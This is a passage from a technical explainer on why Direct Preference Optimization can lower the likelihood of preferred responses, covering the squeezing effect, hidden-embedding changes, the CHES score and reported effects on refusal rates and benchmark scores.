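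K(o, u) measures how similar the two contexts are for this model. It consists of inner products between the logit gradients in the two contexts, so it is large when parameter changes that move the logits in one context also move those in the other. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but has little effect on images that look different.

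A(o) depends only on the model's current prediction in the observed context. It converts each logit change into a log-probability change by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities.

For longer responses, the effects of all the trained tokens add up. Summing the changes over all the tokens of the observed response also gives the inner product g_w·g_l, so gradient entanglement is a special case.

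The formula describes a single small step. To reason about whole training runs, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. This is weaker than assuming that K never changes. In the digit network, where they could compute K directly, its size changed a lot, but the ranking of digits by similarity settled after the early epochs. K is too large to compute for a language model, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, which was also fairly stable. The assumption is plausible but only partly tested, because a stable lower bound does not show that the similarities are stable.

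### Why the likeliest token gains most

The squeezing effect is easiest to derive when the trained and observed contexts are the same and the model's internal representation of the context is fixed, so training changes only the final layer. K then reduces to a single number that affects only the step size.

To push down a token y, the optimiser moves the logits in the direction p − e_y. With an overall step size s, the logits change as follows:

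- the logit of y changes by −s(1 − p_y)
- the logit of every other token i changes by +s × p_i

The other logits therefore rise in proportion to their tokens' current probabilities. Ren (2025) explains the intuition in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. The softmax probability of y is a fraction whose denominator is the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Raising the most likely token's logit is the most effective way to increase that sum, and so to lower y's probability.

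The table shows an invented example with four tokens and s = 1.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down B | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

When the step pushes down D, the four logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.098 and 0.004, and dividing these by their sum, 1.756, gives the new probabilities. B and C lose probability even though their logits went up, because the sum grew by a larger factor than their own terms did. A gains about 0.103, of which about 0.095 comes from B and C and only 0.008 from D.

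For a small step, a token other than y gains probability only if its own probability exceeds Σp² − p_y, where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities. When D is pushed down, this threshold is 0.53, and only A's probability exceeds it. When A is pushed down, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains probability.

Ren and Sutherland use this contrast to explain why on-policy data often work better. A model's own samples consist mostly of tokens like A, while dispreferred responses from another source contain more tokens like D. The measurements by Yan and colleagues do not fully fit this explanation, because they found displacement only in fully on-policy pairs.

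*SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where updates also push down unlikely tokens. It attributes the effect to the growing denominator and says the penalised token is barely affected. That is true of the token's absolute probability but not of its log-probability, since D becomes almost five times less likely in the example.

### What the theory guarantees

Two of Ren and Sutherland's results hold for every starting distribution and step size in this simplified setting. The penalised token always loses probability, because its logit falls while all the others rise. The most likely of the remaining tokens always gains probability, because no other logit rises by more, so its softmax numerator grows faster than the denominator.

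They describe three further patterns only as trends:

- Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose.
- The more concentrated the distribution, the more tokens lose probability to the top one.
- The effect is stronger when the penalised token is already unlikely.

The table shows the last of these only in part. C loses slightly more when the step pushes down D than when it pushes down B, but the top token gains more when the step pushes down B, because B has more probability to lose.

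Ren and Sutherland tested the derivation on a classifier with 50 classes. When all classes were about equally likely, pushing one down raised the others evenly. They then concentrated the probability on a few classes. Pushing down the most likely class moved its probability to the other likely ones. Pushing down a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the most likely class and lowered all the rest, even the fairly likely ones. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary is far larger.

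### When the preferred response cancels the effect

So far we have considered only the downward push on the dispreferred response, but DPO always pairs it with an upward push on the preferred one. Where the two responses continue the same prefix, the softmax terms cancel, leaving the update direction e_w − e_l. This changes only two logits, so there is no squeezing at that token.

Suppose C is the preferred token in the example and D is the dispreferred one. After a step with s = 1, C rises from 0.09 to 0.21 and D falls to 0.003. A and B fall to 0.61 and 0.17, but the top choice, A, is still exactly 3.5 times as likely as B.

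The cancellation is no longer exact after the responses diverge. In Ren's example, the two responses begin "I think" and "I don't believe". "Think" and "don't" both follow "I", so the softmax terms cancel there. Every later token has a different context in each response, so the downward push in one context has no exact counterpart in the other.

How much squeezing remains depends on how similar the contexts are and how likely the tokens are. A preferred token with a probability near 1 has a weak error signal, so it does little to offset the squeeze from an unlikely dispreferred token. We should therefore expect squeezing to grow as DPO separates the two responses. However, a preferred token will gain from squeezing if it is also the model's top choice.

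Ren and Sutherland left the interaction between upward and downward steps to later work, and Ren's thesis tests it with a small model. The model has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicts each token from the one before, using fixed random representations. Ren trained it on preferred and dispreferred sequences of equal length, made of randomly drawn tokens, and kept the upward and downward steps equal in size. Upward steps alone spread the predicted probability more evenly across tokens, but both kinds together made it more concentrated, which Ren attributes to the downward steps.

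This experiment is weaker evidence for the squeezing effect than it looks, because it does not isolate that effect from random drift. All the tokens are random, so the upward and downward pushes on each logit cancel on average and the logits drift by chance. Such drift also tends to make softmax predictions more concentrated.

### Following probe responses through training

The main evidence comes from language models. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each run used 5,000 training pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. They also selected 500 of the training prompts as probes and collected 14 types of response to each. Besides the preferred and dispreferred responses, these included:

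- rephrased versions of both, some keeping the meaning and others the format
- preferred responses to unrelated prompts
- random English sentences
- the preferred response with its words scrambled.

During SFT, the average log-probability of the preferred responses rose from about −130 to −90. Rephrased versions and other ordinary English text became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Scrambled text became less likely throughout. The decomposition predicts this pattern if ordinary sentences are similar enough to the training examples to become more likely along with them early on, when the error signals are large.

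Under DPO, nearly every type of response became less likely. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell more slowly than that of their rephrased versions, which receive the upward push only indirectly. Rephrased versions of the dispreferred responses fell faster than rephrased versions of the preferred ones. Both patterns fit the similarity factor. But similarity does not explain why scrambled text, which resembles neither response, also fell in likelihood much faster than during SFT at the same learning rate. A general shift of probability towards the model's top choice would explain this.

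To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For a response of 100 tokens, the top token's typical probability would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

As Ren points out, each greedy token follows the actual text of the preferred response, not the previous greedy choice, so together the greedy tokens may not form a response the model would write. The top token at a given position can also change during training. The measurement therefore shows that next-token predictions became more concentrated, which is the theory's central prediction, but not that any particular response gained 50 units of log-probability.

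Ren and Sutherland also compared zero, one and ten epochs of SFT before DPO. More SFT made likelihoods fall faster during DPO, which they attribute to more concentrated predictions and less likely dispreferred responses at the start of DPO. Gradient entanglement would also make them fall faster, because SFT shortens the gradient of the preferred response, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Training on both responses before DPO, which makes the dispreferred ones more likely, slowed the fall.

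### How other pairs can outweigh the direct push

Side effects can outweigh the direct upward push on a preferred response because, according to Ren, the direct push comes only once per epoch, while the side effects come from the whole dataset. In an epoch with 5,000 pairs, a preferred response gets one push up from its own pair and a weaker push down from its dispreferred partner. Each of the other 4,999 pairs can also lower its likelihood slightly.

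The argument works only if the small squeezes add up while the upward pushes from other pairs do not. Ren justifies this by calling upward pushes local and squeezing global. But the same similarity factor multiplies both, so the difference must come from their directions. The squeezes plausibly agree in direction, because the same common tokens are often the top choice in many contexts. None of the experiments above measured this directly. The explanation would also help account for the sentiment experiment by Yuan and colleagues, where the two likelihoods moved together even though the gradients within each pair did not predict it.

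The size of the effect varies a great deal in later measurements. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run, the log-probability of the model's top choices rose by 5.85, while that of unrelated responses fell by 27.55, slightly more than that of dispreferred responses. On the same dataset, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 6.24 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, about half as much as in the Pythia model, and by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B.

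Mouiche and Bahi conclude that scale alone does not determine squeezing. But the LLaMA result may be weak evidence that the model resists it. The log-likelihood of the dispreferred responses fell by only 0.88 in that run, so training had barely changed either likelihood.

### Curvature in logit space

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the effect from the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its gradient changes as the logits move. They keep the internal representation fixed, as Ren and Sutherland do. For the loss −log p_y, the curvature is the matrix

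H = diag(p) − p pᵀ

where diag(p) has the token probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small downward step on y changes the error signal g = p − e_y to approximately

g + sHg

The eigenvectors of H are the directions that H only stretches, each by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. Along each eigenvector, the error grows by a factor of 1 + sλ per step, so it grows fastest where the curvature is highest. An upward step has the opposite sign and multiplies the error by 1 − sλ. Training on a preferred token therefore tends to shrink the error, whereas pushing down a token increases it.

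When the step pushes down D in the four-token example, applying H to the error signal predicts changes of +0.12, −0.07, −0.04 and −0.02. The exact changes are +0.10, −0.06, −0.03 and −0.01. The curvature analysis is the same softmax calculation in different coordinates, so it isn't evidence of a separate cause. It is useful because it tracks every token at once and can be used to motivate a remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, which adjusts each step for curvature.

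It also helps explain how squeezing can continue once the predictions are very concentrated. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, H is close to zero and the probabilities hardly move, but an unlikely bystander still loses about 0.98s of log-probability per step, close to the maximum of s. A preferred response that contains a few such tokens can therefore keep losing likelihood, which may partly explain why Im and colleagues found the largest falls in only a few tokens.

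Luo and colleagues reproduced the effect with three classes. They trained on class 0 for ten epochs to imitate SFT, then pushed down the probability of class 1. Class 2 also became less likely, and only class 0 became more likely. They also tracked GPT-2 on a question-answering dataset and Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR. In both cases, sharpness-aware minimisation raised the likelihood of preferred responses compared with ordinary training and stopped the most confident responses from gaining likelihood.

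Their paper uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon. Separating the terms is clearer, because displacement is an outcome and squeezing is one of several mechanisms that can produce it.

### Why the DPO weight does not prevent squeezing

The weight σ(−βm) shrinks as the margin grows, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* that it shrinks too late to stop DPO from pushing down responses that are already unlikely. They apply the three-factor decomposition to models that process both images and text, and focus on pairs for which σ(βm) is between 0.8 and 0.99. With β = 0.1, these pairs have margins between about 14 and 46, and their weights are still between 0.2 and 0.01.

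They consider the problem worse at high β, but the weight then fades at smaller margins. At β = 0.5, the same range covers margins from only 2.8 to 9.2.

A more basic limitation is that DPO initially penalises a response the model would almost never write just as heavily as one it writes often, because every pair starts with the same weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested a variant of DPO that pushes down less on unlikely dispreferred responses, after a modified SFT stage that discourages overconfidence. They used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, the original model scored 84.9%. The score was 86.2% after SFT, 84.9% after ordinary DPO and 89.6% with the new method. In their ablations, most of the gain came from the weaker push. We would expect this if squeezing damages the model, although accuracy is only indirect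 evidence of where the probability went.

Squeezing cannot explain the displacement that Razin and colleagues observed with single-token responses, because the softmax terms cancel when both responses directly follow the same prompt. The cause must involve changes in the model's internal representation.

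## How similar internal representations lower the preferred response

Before a language model scores the next token, it condenses the prompt and the text so far into a vector h, usually of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden embedding. The model also stores a vector of the same size, the unembedding W_z, for each token z in its vocabulary. The logit of z is the inner product W_z·h, so a token tends to be likely when its unembedding has a large magnitude and points in roughly the same direction as h.

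Training changes the unembeddings directly, because they are parameters, and changes the hidden embedding h indirectly, by altering the layers that compute it. If h stayed fixed, a DPO step on two single-token responses would always make the preferred one more likely. Razin and colleagues found that in real models the preferred token can lose nearly all its probability, and they traced the drop to changes in h.

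### One prompt and one-token responses

Their experiment used prompts from the Persona dataset, each of which asks whether a statement is something the model would say. They first trained three open models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with SFT for one epoch on 1,000 such prompts. The labels were single tokens drawn at random from short lists, such as No, Never, Maybe and Perhaps for statements the model should reject. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with β = 0.1. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens, with a different prompt each time, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable training could not explain the results. At least five runs remained in every case.

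The table gives averages over the remaining runs. The third column shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, and the last column shows which tokens had gained the most probability by step 100. The symbol ␣ marks a leading space, which distinguishes otherwise identical tokens.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall | Main gains from start to step 100 |
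|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | ␣Yes +0.60, Yes +0.18, ␣yes +0.13 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | ␣No +0.44, ␣no +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes +0.71, ␣Yes +0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | ␣yes +0.69, yes +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure +0.86 |

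Displacement does not require long responses, many training examples or a model with too little capacity, since it occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model on a single prompt. It also occurred with IPO in place of DPO, although the falls in Gemma-2B under IPO were no larger than 0.03.

The third column measures each fall from the highest probability the preferred token reached, not from its probability before training. Training had often raised that probability in the first few steps. In four of the six cases, the preferred token was more likely after 100 steps than before DPO began, so those cases do not meet Razin and colleagues' definition of likelihood displacement, which compares the start of training with the end. The most extreme example is a run without SFT that trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Sure over Yes. The probability of Sure reached 0.99, then fell to nearly zero as the probability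 of ␣certain rose by 0.93, and had recovered by step 100.

The best-known finding from the experiment is that training a model to prefer No over Never can make it say Yes. In OLMo-1B, Yes had gained 0.40 on average by step 5 and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight remaining runs, while No was among them in only four. By step 25, however, ␣no had gained 0.90 and Yes was no longer among the top gainers. Tokens with the opposite meaning were much rarer among the top gainers in the other models. In Gemma-2B, for example, "yes" was a top gainer at step 5 in two of ten runs, and "Yeah" in one.

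The experiment therefore shows that probability can move to a token with the opposite meaning, but gives little evidence that it stays there. The early steps may still be more relevant to ordinary DPO training, which uses each pair only once or a few times.

### How one update moves the hidden embedding

To explain these results, Razin and colleagues ignore the layers that compute h and treat each context's hidden embedding as a parameter that training can adjust directly, alongside the unembeddings. Researchers call this simplification the unconstrained features model. Razin and colleagues also assume very small training steps.

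Let W_w and W_l be the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. The log-probability of a token z is W_z·h minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so its gradient with respect to h is W_z − W̄. Here W̄ is the average of all the unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. When DPO subtracts one response's gradient from the other's, W̄ cancels. Up to a common positive factor, one step makes three changes:

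- h moves by W_w − W_l
- W_w moves by h
- W_l moves by −h

All the other unembeddings stay where they are. The log-probability of any token z then changes at the rate

(W_z − W̄)·(W_w − W_l) + |h|² × c_z

The second term comes from the two unembeddings. Its coefficient c_z is the same as the one derived earlier for independent logits: 1 − p_w + p_l for the preferred token, −(1 + p_w − p_l) for the dispreferred token and p_l − p_w for every other token. The preferred token's coefficient is never negative.

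The first term comes from the movement of h, which changes every token's logit at once. This movement raises a token's probability if the token's unembedding lies further along the direction W_w − W_l than the average unembedding does. W_w always lies further along that direction than W_l, but it can still fall short of the average if other likely tokens lie further along than W_w. The movement of h then lowers the preferred token's probability, and that probability falls overall if this decrease is larger than the increase from the unembeddings.

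### An example with No, Never and Yes

Suppose a model has only three tokens and its embeddings have two coordinates. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the hidden embedding is (0.472, 2.602) and the model is trained to prefer "No" over "Never".

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Rate from moving h | Rate from moving unembeddings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−3, 6) | 0.85 | −5.4 | +1.4 | −4 |
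| Never (dispreferred) | (−9, 6) | 0.05 | −41.4 | −12.6 | −54 |
| Yes | (9, 3) | 0.10 | +66.6 | −5.6 | +61 |

The first coordinate roughly represents agreement. No and Never both have negative first coordinates, but Never's is more negative. The difference W_w − W_l is (6, 0), so making No more likely relative to Never moves h towards agreement, where Yes has by far the largest coordinate. The log-probability of No falls at a rate of 4 and that of Never at a rate of 54, while that of Yes rises at a rate of 61. The margin between No and Never grows at a rate of 50, so the DPO loss falls.

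If training continues in small steps, No has a probability of only 0.08 and Yes has 0.92 by the time the margin reaches 3.6. At β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.53, but the pair still has 82% of its initial weight, so further training would continue in the same direction.

In this simplified model, No eventually overtakes Yes again because the unembedding of No keeps moving towards h. This happens only at a margin of about 360, where the DPO weight at β = 0.1 is around 10⁻¹⁶, so plain gradient descent would never reach it in practice. The real experiment used RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. With only one training pair, this division largely cancels the effect of the shrinking weight, which may be why several preferred tokens recovered within 100 steps.

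The example also shows why results with frozen hidden embeddings do not contradict the experiment. When h is fixed, only the unembeddings column applies, and "No" gains at a rate of 1.4.

The loss from moving h exceeds the gain from moving the unembeddings only if h is short enough. In the example |h|² is about 7. If it were above 27, with the same probabilities and unembeddings, No would gain probability. The unconstrained features model also assumes that h responds to the gradient as readily as the unembeddings do, whereas in a real network its response depends on all the earlier layers and on the optimiser. So the theory explains how displacement can happen in one-token responses, but it cannot be used to predict its size in a particular model.

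### Are similar tokens the cause?

Razin and colleagues write the rate for the preferred token in a different form. Expanding the first term gives two parts that can be negative:

−(1 − p_w + p_l) × W_w·W_l

−Σ p_z × W_z·(W_w − W_l), summing over all other tokens z

The remaining parts are squared lengths, so they cannot be negative. The paper concludes that displacement has two causes: the alignment between the preferred and dispreferred unembeddings, and the alignment of other tokens' unembeddings with the difference between those two.

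The algebra is correct, but the split between the two causes is arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every unembedding changes W_w·W_l, but it raises or lowers all the logits equally, so the model's predictions and the rates above stay the same. If we add (6, −6) to each unembedding in the example, No becomes (3, 0) and Never becomes (−3, 0). These point in opposite directions, but No still loses probability at a rate of 4.

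Two similar tokens can both lose probability only if a third token lies far enough along W_w − W_l to gain what they lose. If No and Never were the only tokens, their probabilities would have to sum to one, so they could not both fall. Similarity probably matters because what the two tokens have in common largely cancels in W_w − W_l. No and Never both express refusal, and once this shared meaning is mostly gone, what remains can easily point towards something unrelated to either.

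Razin and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They split W_w − W_l into a part along W_w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six cases, and in Gemma-2B with No over Never it was about 20 times as long (3.14 against 0.16). They argue that tokens unrelated or opposite to the preferred one can therefore gain the most probability. This measure changes if we add a common vector to all the unembeddings, so it is suggestive at best. Results were mixed on the more direct test of which tokens actually gained.

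### What other prompts add

With more than one training prompt, an update on one prompt can also change the likelihood of responses to another through the unembeddings. Suppose a second pair, on a different prompt, prefers Sure over Certainly. Its update moves the unembedding of Sure towards the second prompt's hidden embedding and that of Certainly away from it. If the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, Sure also becomes more likely on the first prompt and Certainly less likely. The second pair doesn't include No, but the probabilities must sum to one, so No becomes less likely on the first prompt if the model currently gives Sure a higher probability than Certainly there.

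When responses are single tokens, a second preference pair lowers the likelihood of the first pair's preferred token in two cases. In one, that token is the second pair's dispreferred response. In the other, the second pair does not contain that token, and its own preferred token is already more likely than its dispreferred one. Both cases assume that the hidden embeddings of the two prompts have a positive inner product. Razin and colleagues found that this held for every pair of prompts in their Persona subset, in all three models.

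This is one way that training on a whole dataset can make a preferred response less likely, even when training on that response's pair alone would make it more likely. Unlike in the squeezing account, some of the decrease comes from making other preferred tokens more likely.

### From tokens to whole responses: the CHES score

A longer response has one hidden embedding for each of its tokens, computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The inner product g_w·g_l, which determines the side effect of training on the dispreferred response, then contains a term for every combination of a token in y_w with a token in y_l. For the unembedding parameters, each term is

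α × (hidden embedding in y_w)·(hidden embedding in y_l)

The coefficient α is the inner product of the two tokens' logit gradients, so it depends on the model's next-token probabilities and lies between −2 and 2. The squared length |g_w|² is a sum of the same form, with both embeddings taken from y_w. The preferred response becomes less likely when the first sum exceeds the second by enough to outweigh the remaining terms, which come from the first token and from the trainable hidden embeddings.

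Computing every α would be expensive. Razin and colleagues measured the coefficients for three models on two preference datasets and found that, on average, over 69% were positive. They therefore set them all to one and dropped the remaining terms. If H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings in the preferred response and H_l is the corresponding sum for the dispreferred response, what is left is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

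CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. If H_w = (3, 1) and H_l = (5, 2), the score is 17 − 10 = 7. If a judge had preferred the other response, the score would be 17 − 29 = −12.

The formula has the same form as the gradient entanglement condition g_w·g_l > |g_w|², but it uses sums of hidden embeddings instead of gradients, so computing it takes only a forward pass over the data.

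The word "similarity" is a little misleading. Two identical responses have a score of zero, which makes sense because DPO would not change the model in that case. The score is positive only if H_l extends further than H_w in the direction of H_w, so it depends on both the sizes and the directions of the two sums.

Setting every coefficient to one is a crude approximation. Nearly a third of the coefficients were not positive, and even positive ones can be tiny, because a token that the model already predicts with near certainty has almost no logit gradient. CHES gives that token the same weight as any other. The score is therefore not guaranteed to work, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts the effects of training.

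### Does CHES predict displacement?

Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences between responses to instructions. They used the same procedure as in their edit distance test, but ranked the pairs by CHES score. The five subsets of 512 pairs were centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles, and training lasted one epoch.

On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement in every model tested. Preferred responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring subset and more likely in the lowest-scoring one. A random score would put five subsets in the right order once in 120 attempts on average. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, with IPO and at other learning rates.

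The inner product between the final hidden embeddings of the two responses predicted displacement no better than edit distance had.

One reason for both failures may be that the two measures are symmetric. Swapping the preferred and dispreferred labels reverses the update but leaves both measures unchanged. The swap does change the CHES score, which gives CHES an advantage that has little to do with how well it captures similarity.

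The test was also short, with only 16 updates per model (512 pairs at a batch size of 32). This suits a theory about the immediate effect of a small step, but the score is computed from the model before training, and the hidden embeddings will have changed after thousands of steps. In the single-token runs, probabilities rose, fell and rose again, which suggests that an early ranking may not last.

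### The problem of length

CHES scores depend strongly on the lengths of the two responses. In current models, the hidden embeddings of different responses tend to point in roughly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between them were positive. Each extra token therefore usually increases the magnitude of the summed embeddings.

An extreme case makes the consequence clear. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length one, a preferred response with n_w tokens and a dispreferred response with n_l tokens would have a score of

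n_w × (n_l − n_w)

If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the dispreferred response has 150, the score is 5,000. With the lengths reversed, it is −7,500. The score would then contain no information about meaning. Real embeddings vary more than this, but in the low-scoring pairs that Razin and colleagues show, the preferred response is also often the longer one.

Some of this dependence may be useful, because longer responses probably have larger gradients. But Razin and colleagues did not compare CHES with the simplest alternative, ranking by the difference in length, so it is hard to say how much of the perfect ranking comes from the hidden embeddings.

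For selecting training data, they used a length-normalised version, which replaces each sum with an average:

(H_w/n_w)·(H_l/n_l) − |H_w/n_w|²

In the extreme case above, this version is always zero, so it removes the pure effect of length. It still seems to reflect meaning. Razin and colleagues computed it for pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, a setting in which DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. This is some evidence that the hidden embeddings add information beyond length, but it does not replace a direct test against length in the ranking experiment.

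### Later tests and criticisms

Later work has mostly examined CHES as a filter rather than as a predictor of displacement. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed pairs with high CHES scores from UltraFeedback, and the resulting models did worse on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained with ordinary DPO. They did not report how the likelihood of preferred responses changed, so the filter may have reduced displacement without improving the answers. Scoring 60,000 pairs took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, longer than the 40 minutes that training took.

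In the same paper, Pang and colleagues attribute displacement to pairs whose responses have similar quality ratings. But when they compared the responses using a separate embedding model, the two responses in a pair tended to be further apart when their ratings were close than when their ratings differed widely. They suggest the embedding model may be at fault. Even so, two equally good answers can have little in common, so a small difference in ratings is a poor substitute for measuring how similar the policy's own representations are.

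Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that filtering by CHES score discards pairs that may still contain useful information. This objection would apply even if CHES predicted displacement perfectly.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives some further support for the role of similarity. It describes a single gradient step on one pair of responses written by GPT-4o. The preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, while the likelihood of an independently written response barely changed. The paper suggests that updates to one response also affect responses with related meanings, and that this could cause displacement. However, the preferred response became more likely in this case, so the experiment shows at most that one step has relatively little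 effect on unrelated responses.

A high CHES score also does not show that displacement will be harmful. The ranking experiment measured only how far the likelihood of the preferred responses fell, although *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes the score as flagging pairs that drive catastrophic displacement. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the change in any other response's likelihood, which depends on how its hidden embeddings align with those of y_w and y_l. The signs of the formula's coefficients are hard to predict, so the formula does not establish in general which responses become more likely. Developers have to examine the trained model's outputs to find out whether the lost probability has gone to better or worse answers.

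## Effects on what the trained model writes

A model almost never reproduces a training response word for word, so users notice changes in the total probability of a class of responses, such as refusals or correct solutions, and not in the probability of one particular text. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.8, spread evenly over 1,000 different responses, and DPO makes one of them, the preferred response, a thousand times less likely. If the probabilities of the other 999 stay the same, the model refuses about as often as before. If they fall too, it refuses far less often. The log-probability of the preferred response is the same in both cases.

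### When a falling likelihood is a fault

If the preferred response is only the better of two samples, many unseen responses may be better, so even a perfectly trained policy may make the preferred response less likely, as in the earlier example with three responses. Displacement is then harmless as long as the responses that gain probability are at least as good as the preferred one. In *SSFO*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such preferred responses "silver", as opposed to "golden" ones from human experts or stronger models.

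When the preferred response is a reference solution to a mathematics problem or a correct refusal of a dangerous request, few responses are better and most are worse. Lowering its likelihood is therefore a problem unless the probability goes to other correct solutions or refusals, and the DPO loss does not direct it there.

### Training for refusal that produced compliance

The clearest harmful case comes from Razin and colleagues, who tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. Razin and colleagues always labelled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. They then ran DPO on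 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Models often become somewhat less likely to refuse when developers also train them to be helpful, but the only goal of this training was to make the models refuse.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring No to Never in the single-token experiment. Choosing the winner at random in these cases gave similar results, which suggests that they were not caused by the reward model favouring the less firm refusal in each pair.

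Several variations of the experiment bear on the cause:

- Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered both the likelihood of the preferred responses and the refusal rate. So did training only on pairs with two non-refusals.
- With responses from a range of other models, labelled by people, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop.
- Adding an SFT term for the preferred responses to the loss prevented the drop on the original pairs, as did discarding the pairs with high CHES scores.

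Replacing or discarding pairs changes what the model learns from the data as well as how much displacement occurs. Adding the SFT term keeps the pairs unchanged, so it gives better evidence that falling likelihoods caused the loss of refusals, although it also trains the model directly to refuse. Together, these tests come closer to isolating a gradient mechanism than any other study of DPO's effect on a model's outputs.

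The experiment does not establish which mechanism made the models more compliant. Squeezing alone would probably have favoured refusals, since these were the models' usual response. The shift towards compliance fits changes in the hidden embeddings better. The experiment shows that DPO can undo safety training, but the models are small and date from 2024, so it does not show how often this happens in current practice.

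Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that displacement causes a similar failure in models that process images. Good and bad descriptions of a picture share many correct words, such as the names of objects. If DPO makes those words less likely, the model may rely on what usually appears in text and describe things that are not in the picture. Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with a loss that weakens the push on the dispreferred response once the margin is large enough. The preferred responses stopped losing implicit reward, and the models generally did better on hallucination tests than models trained with DPO. These results are consistent with the explanation but do not isolate displacement as the cause, because the new loss also adjusts its target to the length of the responses and the weaker push affects more than the likelihood of preferred responses.

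### Better answers despite displacement

Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because DPO has a good record there. Measurements by Im and colleagues partly support this. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning and on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

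| Model | Win rate before DPO | Win rate after DPO | Average change on the seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | −2.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | −3.3 points |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | −1.6 points |

(The win rates are adjusted for the length of the answers. Without the adjustment, Llama's fell slightly, from 25.1% to 24.2%.)

Answers to open-ended requests improved, but average benchmark scores fell. The changes varied widely between tests. Llama gained 4.7 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but lost more than 9 points on each of two other tests.

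Im and colleagues looked at individual tokens to see how answers can improve while likelihoods fall. A few tokens account for much of the fall in the Llama model. For the other two models, the researchers counted a token as an outlier if its log-ratio was below −2, which means it had become at least 7.4 times less likely.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens measured | 58,655 | 55,261 |
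| Outliers | 2,880 (4.9%) | 1,016 (1.8%) |
| Average log-ratio of all tokens | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Average log-ratio of outliers | −4.09 | −5.90 |
| Lowest log-ratio | −22.6 | −57.4 |

Multiplying the counts by the averages shows that the outliers account for about two-thirds of the net fall in both models. A typical non-outlier token became only about 10% less likely in Mistral and 5% in OLMo.

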